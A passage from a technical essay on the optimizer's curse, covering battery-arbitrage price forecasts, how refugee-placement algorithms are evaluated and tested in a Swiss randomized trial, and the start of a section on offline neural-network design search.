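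Bands that wide also block good trades. If the prices in two hours truly differ by 20, trading between them earns 15 after costs, but their forecasts would differ by the required 51.5 on only about 1 per cent of days. *Online Energy Storage Arbitrage under Imperfect Predictions* (2025) likewise objects that stochastic and robust optimization often lead to strategies so cautious that they miss profitable trades.

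A band of the same width in every hour has the same effect as a higher trading fee, so it doesn't change which pair of hours looks best. Wider bands for hours with less reliable forecasts can change the choice, much as shrinkage reorders projects only when some estimates are noisier than others. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion also acts like a higher fee. If an analyst halves each forecast's distance from the day's average, the battery trades only when the original spread is more than twice the cost.

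Neither remedy would raise average profit if each forecast already equaled the expected price given everything the operator knew. In the equal-price example, an operator who knew that prices never differ would forecast the same price for every hour and leave the battery idle. Least squares estimates this expected price, so forecasts from a regression fitted to plenty of data are already partly shrunk.

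*Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment* (Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method in Australia. For each half-hour of the day, the method averages the most extreme 5 per cent of forecast errors in each direction over the previous 28 days. It uses these averages to adjust the buying and selling prices, and adjusts more when errors have been volatile. It also keeps a little charge in reserve for price spikes that the forecast misses.

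On 12 representative days in 2025, trading on the market operator's unadjusted forecast earned about 55 per cent of what perfect foresight would have earned, while the full method earned 60 to 61 per cent. The full method's result includes the benefit of the reserve, so it doesn't measure the effect of the price adjustment alone. Twelve days is also a short test, and the most extreme 5 per cent of 28 errors comes from only one or two days.

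*Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) points out that this kind of caution can make a battery's owner appear to be withholding power strategically when the owner is only responding rationally to uncertain prices.

### Why the price level hardly matters

An analyst could instead use decision-focused training, which trains the price forecast on trading profit. Mukherjee and Panda show that this training gives the forecast very little information about the general level of prices.

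Suppose a battery buys T MWh during the day and finishes with the same charge it started with. If its round-trip efficiency is η, it sells ηT MWh. Now add k to every price. The battery pays kT more for what it buys and receives kηT more for what it sells, so its profit changes by

−k(1 − η)T

If a battery has no losses (η = 1), adding the same amount to every price doesn't change the choice of schedule. At an efficiency of 85 per cent, raising every price by 1,000 rupees per MWh has the same effect on that choice as adding 150 rupees to the cost of each MWh bought. An error in the level of the daily price curve therefore affects the schedule only through this small change in cost, whereas errors in the curve's shape can lead directly to bad trades.

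Training on profit also tends to favor a forecast level that is too high. SPO+, the decision-focused loss from the routing problem, uses a plan optimized for imaginary prices, which equal the real prices plus twice the forecast's errors. The doubled errors create spreads that don't exist, so the optimizer's curse arises inside the training loss. With a regression forecast for the Indian market, the battery would buy 5.25 MWh a day at the imaginary prices, compared with 5.04 at the real ones. Raising the forecast level acts as a kind of guard band, because it adds a hidden cost to every purchase and brings trading back down.

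For this battery, it takes a hidden cost of 172 rupees per MWh to remove the excess. Shifting the forecast by k shifts the imaginary prices by 2k, so the required shift is

k = 172/[2 × (1 − 0.85)] = 573 rupees per MWh

At 95 per cent efficiency, the shift would be about 2,500 rupees, because each rupee added to the price level adds less hidden cost. But the preference for a shift is weak, since the 573-rupee shift lowers the average loss by only about 19 rupees a day, out of about 5,500.

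Practical versions of the method add a squared-error term to the loss to keep the forecast closer to real prices. With Mukherjee and Panda's setting for their simplest version, the combined loss is lowest when the forecast's level is only 34 rupees too high. But in the first year of data the trained forecast was about 2,450 rupees too high. Gradient descent moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat, and they allowed only 150 training steps at each monthly update. In one run, least squares cut the regression's constant term from 5,900 to 1,200 rupees between July and October 2022, while decision-focused training lowered it only from 6,000 to 4,800. With 5,000 steps per update, the forecast was about 430 rupees too high on average.

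### Cutting forecasts to a price cap

A forecast with the right shape but the wrong level would do little damage if the operator used it directly. But India's regulator caps the ordinary day-ahead price, at 12,000 rupees per MWh from April 2022 and 10,000 from April 2023. An operator may reasonably lower any forecast above the cap to the cap, because the real price can't exceed it and the change can only reduce the error.

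Mukherjee and Panda give a two-period example of how this can go wrong. The real prices are 5 and 10, the cap is 10, and buying and selling one unit costs 4 in total. The battery loses no energy.

| Forecast used | Forecast spread | Does the battery trade? | Profit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 14 | 7 | Yes | 1 | 10 |
| 7 and 10, after the cut | 3 | No | 0 | 2 |

The original forecast exaggerates the spread but leads to the right trade. Capping it reduces the squared error by 80 per cent but removes the entire profit. If every forecast price is above the cap, capping makes them all equal and the battery stays idle all day. For a battery with no losses, this can happen even to a forecast with the correct shape and zero SPO+ loss, so a guarantee about the training loss doesn't cover the capped forecast.

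The first year of Indian data shows the cost. Mukherjee and Panda measure regret per MW of battery capacity per year:

| How the operator used the same decision-focused forecast | Regret (thousand rupees) |
|---|---|
| Cut to the cap | 652 |
| Not cut | 564 |
| With its daily average replaced by the regression's | 493 |
| Ordinary regression, for comparison | 445 |

Cutting made no difference once the daily average was right. Even without cutting, the high level reduced profit because it acted as an extra cost of buying and discouraged profitable trades.

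Most of the loss from cutting came on a few days. Cutting cost almost nothing when it affected up to a quarter of the day's 96 quarter-hours, but 4.4 per cent of the perfect-foresight profit when it affected between a quarter and a half. The battery typically sold in 16 to 23 quarter-hours a day. If fewer than that reach the cap, the battery would usually sell at full power in them anyway. If more do, their forecasts are all equal, so the optimizer cannot pick out the ones with the highest prices.

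Capping the forecasts during training didn't solve the problem, because the loss has zero gradient wherever a forecast is above the cap. Mukherjee and Panda recommend "anchoring", which takes the day's average price from a separate model and trains only the shape of prices within the day on profit.

### The Indian test

Mukherjee and Panda compared three statistical forecasts, the equal-weight average of the three, and five decision-focused variants. The first statistical forecast is a least-squares regression on prices from the previous day and the previous week. The second uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The third is a LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, fitted separately to each quarter-hour. Four of the decision-focused variants use SPO+, one of them with a neural network. The fifth adds random noise to the forecasts during training and averages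 the resulting schedules.

The battery can deliver 1 MW for about four hours. Mukherjee and Panda tuned the decision-focused variants on data from July 2022 to June 2023, then tested everything on the next 1,158 days, up to August 2026. A battery with perfect foresight would have earned 6.67 million rupees a year. The forecasts fell short of this by:

| Forecast | Regret (thousand rupees a year) |
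|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the three statistical forecasts | 243 |
| LASSO | 271 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 290 |
| Gradient boosting | 294 |
| Linear models trained with SPO+, three variants | 309–314 |
| Least-squares regression | 317 |
| Linear model trained with added noise | 350 |
| Previous day's prices | 414 |

The average beat the best decision-focused variant by 47,000 rupees (95 per cent interval 34,000 to 59,000), or 0.7 per cent of the perfect-foresight profit. It also did better for all eight battery designs tested, which varied in duration, efficiency, wear cost and starting charge. Training for longer, with 2,000 steps per update, removed most of the early error in the price level, but regret on the test days hardly changed for the linear SPO+ variants and rose for the other two.

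The average probably does well because it leaves the optimizer less noise to exploit. In the equal-price example, averaging three forecasts with independent errors would reduce the spread from 39 to 22.5. Real forecasts share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. If all three forecasts lead to the same schedule, that schedule is also best for their average, so averaging can only help when they disagree. The average's regret was lower than the mean regret of the three forecasts by 23,000 rupees a year on the one-third of days when they disagreed least, and by 118,000 on the one-third when they disagreed most. Weights chosen from past profits did no better than equal weights, which are also hard to beat in share portfolios.

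Mukherjee and Panda had found the LASSO and the average in earlier exploratory work on the same data, including the test days, so the test is less reliable for those two forecasts than for the decision-focused variants. They therefore ran another comparison on 53 later days, in September and October 2026. This time the ordinary regression did best, with a regret of 267,000 rupees a year, against 290,000 for the average and at least 312,000 for the decision-focused variants. The gap between the regression and the average could easily be due to chance.

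### Other markets and other baselines

Several groups have developed decision-focused price forecasts for batteries, including Sang and colleagues (2022) and Smets and colleagues (2025, 2026). Alkhulaifi and colleagues (2026) reported strong results from combining decision-focused training with automated feature engineering, in which software builds the model's input variables. Mukherjee and Panda didn't replicate these methods, and suggest that the value of decision-focused training depends on the market and on how the operator uses the forecast.

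Their results show how much the conclusion also depends on the comparison. They repeated the test on German day-ahead prices for 2016 and 2017, which never came near the market's price limits. The table gives the extra regret from decision-focused training as a percentage of the perfect-foresight profit, so negative figures favour decision-focused training. Asterisks mark differences whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

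| Test | Days | Linear SPO+ model against least-squares regression | SPO+ neural network against average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2023–26 | 1,158 | −0.1 | +0.7* |
| India, September–October 2026 | 53 | +0.5* | +0.5 |
| Germany, 2016–17 | 731 | −3.8* | +1.8 |

The two linear models in the third column use the same inputs, so the difference in their results mainly reflects how they were trained. In Germany, decision-focused training clearly improved the linear model, but the LASSO and the average did better still. A study that compared only the two linear models would have reported a success. As on the courier's grid, changing the model helped more than changing the loss.

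The number of test days also matters. With 53 days, the interval for the difference between the neural network and the average runs from 45,000 rupees a year in the network's favor to 135,000 against it. A test that short can't detect the 47,000-rupee difference that was clear over 1,158 days.

The markets also differ greatly in how predictable they are. A battery that used the previous day's prices as its forecast would have earned 94 per cent of the perfect-foresight profit in the long Indian test but only 15 per cent in the German one. Even the best forecast lost 24 per cent of that profit in Germany, compared with under 4 per cent in India. SPO+'s doubled errors also created far more false opportunities in Germany, where they raised the energy bought from 2.58 to 4.08 MWh a day. A better forecast can add much more profit in a market like Germany's, so a large gain in one market is weak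 evidence about another.

### Ranking the hours

If the price level hardly matters, average forecast error is a poor guide to profit. Suppose prices in two successive hours are 30 and 36, and trading costs 2. A forecast of 50 and 56 has an average error of 20, but the battery still buys in the first hour and sells in the second, earning 4. A forecast of 34 and 33 has an average error of only 3.5, but the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

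Falezza (2026), in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, proposes judging a forecast by how well it ranks the hours, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order)/(all pairs)

A τ of 1 means that the forecast ranks prices perfectly, 0.9 means that it puts 95 per cent of pairs in the right order, and 0 means that it gets as many pairs wrong as right. Falezza studied a battery on German and Swiss markets from 2020 to 2025, including the intraday market, where traders can adjust until shortly before delivery. Intraday trading on forecasts with a τ above roughly 0.85 to 0.95 earned up to 97 to 100 per cent of the revenue possible with perfect foresight. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast gave a τ near zero and earned 33 per cent.

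That 33 per cent suggests that τ doesn't capture everything useful in a forecast. One possible reason is that τ counts every pair of periods equally, while a battery's profit depends mainly on identifying the cheapest and most expensive ones. A forecast can rank the mid-priced periods badly without reducing that profit much.

When trading has a cost, two forecasts that rank prices the same way can lead to different decisions, although Falezza argues that they lead to the same ones. In Mukherjee and Panda's example, a forecast of 7 and 14 ranks the two periods the same way as a forecast of 7 and 10, but only the first leads to a trade. The battery's owner needs to know which period is more expensive and whether the price difference is large enough to cover the cost of trading.

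Better intraday forecasts may also matter less than how the owner divides the battery's capacity between markets. In Falezza's study, keeping capacity on standby to stabilize the grid's frequency earned 6.5 times as much per MW as intraday trading.

### What full predictive distributions add

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible prices for each hour and the probability of each. An owner who fixes a schedule in advance and cares only about average profit gains nothing from it if they already have a correct forecast of the average price in each hour, just as the courier needed only the average cost of each road.

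The distribution becomes useful when the owner can make a trade conditional on the price or wants to avoid large losses. A popular approach uses limit orders, which execute only at a set price or better. The owner picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts. She might offer to buy in the cheap hour at any price up to the 90th percentile of its forecast, and to sell in the expensive hour at any price down to the 10th percentile of its forecast.

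Researchers have used the profit from this strategy to compare probabilistic forecasts. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) shows that this comparison can favour a forecast that exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose prices in the two hours are independent and normally distributed, with means of 30 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Assume that both orders go through or neither does, and that there are no costs or energy losses. With the correct distribution, the limits are 42.8 for buying and 47.2 for selling, both orders go through 81 per cent of the time, and the average profit is 27.5. A forecast that doubles the standard deviation moves the limits to 55.6 and 34.4. The orders then go through 99 per cent of the time, and the average profit rises to 30. Profit is higher with the worse forecast because the limits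 from the correct one block many trades that would have made money.

Hirsch and Ziel also object that the strategy treats each hour separately, although electricity prices in different hours tend to move together. Suppose each hour's forecast error has a standard deviation of 10. The error in the spread between two hours then has a standard deviation of 14.1 if the errors are independent, but only 4.5 if their correlation is 0.9. A guard band set separately for each hour also ignores this correlation. It protects mainly against errors in the price level, which barely affect the battery's profit, so it blocks trades whose spread the owner could forecast quite well.

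A joint distribution of all 24 prices avoids this problem. The owner can draw many possible days from it and choose the schedule with the best average profit, or the best trade-off between average profit and the average loss on the worst days. Hirsch and Ziel recommend this approach for decisions, but warn that the resulting profit is a weak test of the forecasts, because quite different distributions can lead to the same schedule and so earn the same amount.

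## Placing refugees by predicted employment

A battery's owner can use the exchange's published prices to work out what any schedule would have earned, but a resettlement agency learns only whether a refugee found work in the town where it placed her, not whether she would have found work elsewhere. To estimate how much a new way of placing refugees would help, researchers have to predict the missing outcomes, and they have usually done so with the same model that chose the placements.

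A 2018 proposal started a dispute about placing refugees by predicted employment. The Swiss government later tested the method in a randomized trial, so this is one of the few cases where a predicted gain can be compared with a measured one.

### The 2018 proposal

In January 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed a method with three stages:

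1. *Modeling.* For each location, fit a separate model to the refugees who went there in the past. It predicts employment from characteristics such as age, gender, country of origin and language. Applying every model to a new arrival gives her predicted chance of a job at every location.
2. *Mapping.* Families move together, so combine the predictions for each family. If member i has a chance aᵢ at some location, the chance that at least one member finds work there is 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ), assuming that the chances are independent. Two adults with chances of 30 and 20 per cent have a joint chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent.
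3. *Matching.* Assign every family to a location so that the average of these joint chances is as high as possible, while sending each location only as many families as it really received.

Because of the capacity limits, the method can't gain by sending everyone to the towns with the most jobs. Suppose each of two towns can take one refugee. The first refugee has a 50 per cent chance of a job in town A and 30 per cent in town B, and the second has 40 and 20 per cent. Both possible assignments give 0.7 expected jobs. But if the second refugee speaks the language of town B, and so has a 40 per cent chance there too, sending her to B and the first refugee to A gives 0.9 expected jobs. The method gains only from such interactions between people and places. In Switzerland, for example, Bansak and colleagues found that speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than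 in German-speaking ones.

They tested the method on past arrivals whose outcomes they had kept out of the fitting:

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees in the data | 33,782, from 2011 to 2016 | 22,159, from 1999 to 2013 |
| Refugees placed in the test | 919, from the third quarter of 2016 | 888, from 2013 |
| Outcome | Employed 90 days after arrival | Employed at the end of the third calendar year |
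| Employment with the actual placements | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted employment with the optimized placements | 48% | 26% |

These are relative gains of about 41 and 73 per cent. Bansak told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that governments could achieve them at almost no additional cost. The 2018 paper said the method should ideally be tested in a randomized trial. In May 2018 the Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind the work, announced a test in Switzerland.

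### Judging a policy with its own model

The figures of 48 and 26 per cent are averages of predictions for placements that the optimizer chose because their predictions were high. Keeping the test refugees out of the data used to fit the models does not prevent the optimizer's curse here, because the models' errors are already fixed when the new refugees arrive and the optimizer can exploit those errors for any group.

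The practice is common in research on data-driven decisions. Bastani and colleagues screened 875 papers from a decade of *Management Science* and found 55 that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a model, and 35 used exactly the same model for this as for the optimization. Nine of the 55 gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

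Four papers fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data, which is the usual remedy for the curse that comes from noise. To see when this works, write Q(x, t) for the true average outcome of a person with characteristics x at location t, and Q̂(x, t) for the evaluation model's estimate. If the policy sends this person to π(x), the evaluation overstates the policy's result by the average over people of

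Q̂(x, π(x)) − Q(x, π(x))

This averages zero if the evaluation model's errors are pure noise, independent of the data used to produce the policy. It does not average zero if misspecification or regularization gives the evaluation model the same errors as the model used to choose the policy, because the policy then favors locations where both models overestimate employment.

Misspecification does this in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a peaked benefit. When the benefit peaks at 1 for a treatment size of t = 0.9, the line has a mean squared error of only 0.0325, but an optimizer using it chooses t = 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.95 and the true benefit is 0. An analyst who splits a large dataset in two and fits a line to each half gets the same line both times, so the second fit confirms the first one's wrong prediction.

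### False gains from regularization

Even a model flexible enough to represent the true relationship may not avoid this, because flexible models need regularization, which Bastani and colleagues show can create false gains on its own.

In their example, an agency sends almost all refugees to location B and very few to location A. Each refugee has one characteristic x, which averages zero and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The outcome, say a score for how well she settles in, equals 10x plus noise at either location, so no placement policy can raise the average. The analyst fits

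predicted outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 1 for location B and 0 for location A. The model is well-specified, because β₁ = 0, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = 0 is the truth.

Since t is nearly always 1, x and tx are nearly identical in the data, so any β₂ and β₃ that add up to 10 fit almost equally well. The analyst uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to β₁² + β₂² + β₃² to the squared error. This sum is 100 for the true coefficients (0, 10, 0) and 50 for (0, 5, 5). The fitted β₂ and β₃ are therefore both close to 5, unless the data contain enough refugees from A to outweigh the penalty.

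This model correctly predicts 10x at B but wrongly predicts 5x at A. A refugee with x = −1 scores −10 on average wherever she goes, but the model predicts −5 at A. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A and everyone else to B. The model predicts an average score of about 2.0 for this policy, but the true average is 0.

If one refugee in a thousand went to A, the mistake would add only 0.025 to the mean squared error, while the outcomes have a variance of about 100, so held-out data from the same agency would show an excellent fit. Sample splitting would give the same false gain of 2.0, because the penalty would also pull the coefficients close to 5 and 5 in a second sample. If the share of refugees at A stayed fixed, the bias would disappear as the data grew, because the penalty would become relatively weaker. But an agency with dozens of locations and many kinds of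 refugees will always have some combinations that rarely occurred.

### A simulation with nothing to gain

To find out whether this could matter at a realistic scale, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data. They gave each simulated refugee characteristics with the same frequencies as in the 2018 study and placed them at random among 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of employment was

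½ × (effect of the refugee) + ½ × (effect of the location)

Refugees' characteristics and locations do not interact in their effect on employment, so when every location is full, any assignment gives the same expected number of jobs. The researchers fitted models to data on 33,000 refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 new ones, and repeated this with 250 test groups.

Boosted decision trees fitted separately to each location, the kind of model used in 2018, produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent when the true gain was zero. Published estimates for refugee placement range from 22 to 75 per cent, so a gain in that range could appear even if the method did nothing. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn against treating those models as safe, because the ranking of the models changed when they altered the simulation.

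They also evaluated the policy with models fitted to bootstrap samples of the training data, a check that Ahani and colleagues had used for a similar system in 2021. This reduced the false gain from boosted trees but left it large. It didn't reduce the false gain from a regularized regression, whose errors were nearly the same in every sample.

The simulation shows that the evaluation can't distinguish a useful policy from a useless one. The 2018 policy may still have been useful because, as Bastani and colleagues say, a place's effect on employment may well vary among real refugees.

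### Counting only placements that happened

When past placements were random, an analyst can evaluate a new policy without predicting any missing outcomes. Suppose the agency has been sending a share π(a) of refugees to each location a, regardless of their prospects. The new policy would send refugee i to gᵢ. By chance, some refugees really went where the policy would have sent them, and inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only their outcomes:

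IPW estimate = (1/N) Σ 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) × Yᵢ/π(Aᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the refugee's actual location, and Yᵢ is 1 if she found work and 0 if she didn't. The term 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) is 1 if she went where the policy would send her and 0 otherwise. If a location receives 2 per cent of all refugees, about one in fifty of those the policy would send there actually went there, so each one who did counts fifty times.

A refugee enters the sum with probability π and then has weight 1/π. Over many repetitions of the random placement, the probability and the weight cancel, so the average estimate equals the policy's true result. The evaluation uses no model, so the optimizer has no errors to exploit. But the analyst must know the probabilities, every placement the policy makes must have had some chance of happening, and the policy must not depend on the outcomes used to evaluate it.

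The drawback of IPW is that its estimates are noisy. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally large locations, only about 23 refugees match. If 34 per cent of them have jobs, the 95 per cent interval for the employment rate is about ±19 percentage points. In the simulation, IPW was right on average, but the individual estimates varied too much to be useful.

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) adds a model to reduce the noise. With μᵢ(a) for the model's prediction for refugee i at location a, the estimate is

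AIPW estimate = (1/N) Σ [μᵢ(gᵢ) + 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) × (Yᵢ − μᵢ(Aᵢ))/π(Aᵢ)]

The first term is the employment rate the model predicts under the policy. The second corrects it using the model's errors for refugees who actually went where the policy would have sent them. Suppose the model predicts 47 per cent employment, but the matched refugees' employment rate, properly weighted, was 7 percentage points lower than the model predicted for them. The estimate is then 40 per cent. The estimator is unbiased even if the model is poor, provided that the placement probabilities are right.

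In the ridge example, refugees with a negative x who went to A did as badly as those at B, so the correction removes the false gain on average. But if only one refugee in a thousand went to A, a test sample of 2,000 would contain about one person with a negative x who went there, and the whole correction would depend on her outcome, multiplied by a thousand.

The variance of the AIPW estimate is

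(1/N²) Σ [(1 − π(gᵢ))/π(gᵢ)] × (Yᵢ(gᵢ) − μᵢ(gᵢ))²

where Yᵢ(gᵢ) is the outcome refugee i would have at gᵢ. A better model makes the last factor smaller. It can't make it very small for employment, though, because even someone who knew that a refugee had exactly a 40 per cent chance of a job couldn't predict whether she would get one.

Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, such as the 30,000 or so records in the refugee case. That is enough to fit a model that looks accurate and stable, but too little for IPW estimates to provide convincing evidence against it.

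### The original gains estimated again

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 group before making it public. The reply came in May 2026, when Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, estimated the American gains again with IPW and AIPW. They used two setups. The first kept the data, predictions and placements of the 2018 study and pooled four quarters of arrivals. The second used all placements from 2016 and a newer model, Bayesian additive regression trees. The table gives their main estimates of the gain in employment, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals:

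| Method of evaluation | Original models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| AIPW with matching rates counted from the data | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The last row replaces π(a) with the share of refugees recommended for location a who went there. This makes the intervals narrower. But if nobody recommended for a location went there, the second term is zero for that location, so the model's prediction is not corrected.

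Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with small locations merged, with estimated placement probabilities and with refugees placed one at a time. All 30 estimates of the gain are positive, and 23 have intervals clearly above zero. But the estimates draw on much the same refugees, so they are far from independent.

According to the reply, the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates make a gain of zero look unlikely, and the model's prediction is not consistently higher than the others. But they can't show that the prediction was accurate. With the original models, the AIPW interval is compatible with a prediction 18 points too high or 10 points too low. The data are easily compatible with a predicted gain twice as large as the true one.

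Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization made their models too cautious. Boosting limits the size of each tree and how much it can change the prediction, which tends to pull predictions towards the average. If a model detects enough of the interactions to find good placements but underestimates how large those interactions are, the real gain will be larger than predicted. The Bayesian trees give posterior means, which Smith and Winkler's remedy for projects also uses. Posterior means are correct on average, even after selection, if the prior is right.

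Regularization has the opposite effect in the ridge example, because the direction of the error depends on what the penalty favors. Pulling every location's prediction towards a common average makes places look more alike and hides real gains, whereas the ridge penalty splits one effect between two coefficients and makes identical places look different. Model family alone doesn't determine the direction, since the simulation with 60 per cent false gains also used boosted trees.

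### The Swiss trial

In September 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the trial that the 2018 paper had called for. The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration used the method between January 2020 and June 2023. For each eligible case, which could be a family or a single person, a computer chose at random whether to recommend the canton selected by the algorithm or a canton drawn at random within the usual quotas, which approximates normal Swiss practice.

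Placement officers saw the recommended canton but not the source of the recommendation, and they followed it about 97 per cent of the time. The refugees didn't know the source either. Each group had its own identical copy of the quotas, so the two groups didn't compete for places and the algorithm couldn't send more people to cantons with stronger labor markets. Any difference in employment therefore had to come from better matches between people and cantons.

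The main outcome, fixed in advance, was the share of months in which a case's adults had jobs during the first three years:

| Year of placement | Cases | Months employed, random recommendation | Gain from the algorithm, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | 2.7 | 0.39 to 5.03 |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |

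A gain of 2.2 points is about 0.8 extra months of work over three years, or 10 per cent more than with random recommendations. The evidence supports this gain but is not overwhelming. The interval only just excludes zero, and when Bansak and colleagues counted individuals instead of cases, it included zero, running from −0.10 to 4.01.

The gain grew over time. In the 36th month, the share of cases with at least one working adult was 5.2 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 9.2) higher than the comparison group's 47.7 per cent.

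The larger gain in the later years needs more caution, because the analysis plan had not specified a split by year. It did include a warning that the pandemic might weaken models trained on earlier data, and the results fit that explanation. Throughout the trial, the algorithm moved refugees to cantons that it ranked highly for them. Within the upper half of the rankings, a higher rank had almost no connection with actual employment for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but it did have one for those placed later. The gains in the two periods differ by 4.6 points, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without.

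### Why the trial found less than the backtest

The 2018 backtest predicted a rise of 11 percentage points in Swiss third-year employment. The closest figure from the trial, the gain in individual employment in the 36th month, was 4.6 points (interval 0.8 to 8.5), which Bansak and colleagues describe as roughly half the prediction. The relative gains differ much more, at 73 per cent in the backtest and 10 per cent in the trial, mainly because far more refugees now find work anyway. About 45 per cent of the comparison group had jobs in the 36th month, compared with 15 per cent in the 2013 data.

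The optimizer's curse could account for part of the missing 6 points. But the trial also tested a more restricted policy under different conditions:

- Each national-origin group had to be spread across the cantons in fixed proportions. The backtest had no such rule, so it could send people to cantons where their language or existing community would help them.
- The backtest placed a whole year's arrivals at once. In the trial, the algorithm had to place each case before it knew who would arrive next.
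- Duplicating the quotas left the algorithm only half of the cases and places to work with, and larger pools allow better matches.
- The deployed models used fewer characteristics. The Swiss register had no information on education, work experience or knowledge of the local language.
- The models first learned from data collected before the pandemic, which then disrupted hotels, restaurants and other common first employers.
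- The agency optimized the share of months employed over three years, whereas the backtest optimized employment at the end of the third calendar year.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, so the trial can't tell us how much of the 11 points was an illusion.

A fairer test of the curse compares the trial's result with the prediction for the policy the agency actually used. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months employed, and the trial measured a larger gain of 3.9. But the interval for the measured gain is wide enough that the prediction could still have been up to about 1.9 points too high. For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the models also predicted a gain, but the trial found no clear effect, perhaps because of the pandemic.

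The restrictions may also explain why the later prediction was accurate. Fixed quotas and few characteristics leave an optimizer fewer errors to exploit. The later prediction's accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the 2018 prediction, which was for a much less restricted policy, was accurate too.

### Policies designed to pass a later test

The Swiss results came more than six years after the trial began. An agency that can't wait that long may have to rely on IPW and past placements, but it can choose a policy that it can evaluate with those data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) develops a method for choosing such a policy.

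The usual policy gives each person whatever treatment has the best forecast. Only a few people in the test data will have received the treatment it picks for them, so the IPW estimate is noisy and even a real improvement may fail a significance test. Inference-aware optimization chooses a policy using both the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error.

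Take the choice between one treatment and no treatment. The policy can change person n's probability of treatment by αₙ from its past value. If treatment is worth τₙ to this person, and ηₙ is the variance of the IPW estimate of τₙ, then

expected gain = (1/N) Σ τₙαₙ

(standard error)² = (1/N²) Σ ηₙαₙ²

The z-score is highest when αₙ is proportional to τₙ/ηₙ, so the policy makes large changes for people whose benefit is big and easy to measure, and stays close to past practice for the rest. Doubling every αₙ doubles both the gain and the standard error, which leaves the z-score the same. Scaling up all the changes together therefore increases the gain without lowering the z-score, until somebody's probability reaches 0 or 1. Any further gain lowers the z-score.

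Suppose each of 50 people has a 50 per cent chance of treatment, and treatment is worth 1 to each of them. ηₙ is 1 for half of them and 100 for the other half.

| Policy | Treatment probability, low-noise and high-noise group | Expected gain per person | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 100% and 100% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Highest z-score | 100% and 50.5% | 0.25 | 5.0 |

The second policy produces half the gain of the first, but the agency will almost certainly be able to show that it works. With the first policy, the agency probably couldn't tell the gain from noise.

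Bastani and colleagues tried the method on data from an experiment that had sent pharmacy patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model fitted to about 475,000 patients predicted that choosing the best message for each person would raise the vaccination rate by 20 per cent. The IPW estimate from another 203,000 patients was an increase of 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy achieved a similar increase that was significant at the 95 per cent level. It gave about half the patients a fixed message and chose at random among several for the others.

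They also simulated refugee placement with and without interactions between people and locations. The model predicted very large gains in every case. Without interactions, no gain was possible, and no inference-aware policy passed the test. With small interactions, the usual policy failed the test, but some inference-aware policies passed at the 99 per cent level and achieved about as much gain.

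The method still needs a model to estimate τₙ and ηₙ, and in the flu experiment that model's predictions were far too optimistic even for the inference-aware policies. Only the IPW result on held-out data is a fair estimate of the gain. The agency must also choose one policy before looking at that result, because testing many policies and keeping the best would bring back the optimizer's curse.

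## Searching a neural network for the best design

Chemists and engineers often want a design nobody has made yet, such as a protein that binds more strongly or a robot that runs faster, whereas a resettlement agency chooses among towns that have all received refugees before. One common method is to train a neural network to predict performance, using designs that have already been tested, and then search for the design with the highest predicted score. Researchers call this offline model-based optimization, "offline" because the search can't take new measurements.

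When a firm picks from a fixed list of noisy estimates, the winner's expected error grows only slowly with the length of the list if the errors stay about the same size. But a search over designs can reach designs for which the errors are far larger.

### How a search leaves the data

The simplest search is gradient ascent. It starts from a known design x₀ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

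xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ)

Here f̂ is the network's prediction, ∇f̂ lists its slope in each feature of the design, and η sets the step size. Ordinary training keeps f̂ close to the measurements at the measured designs but does not penalize its error at other designs.

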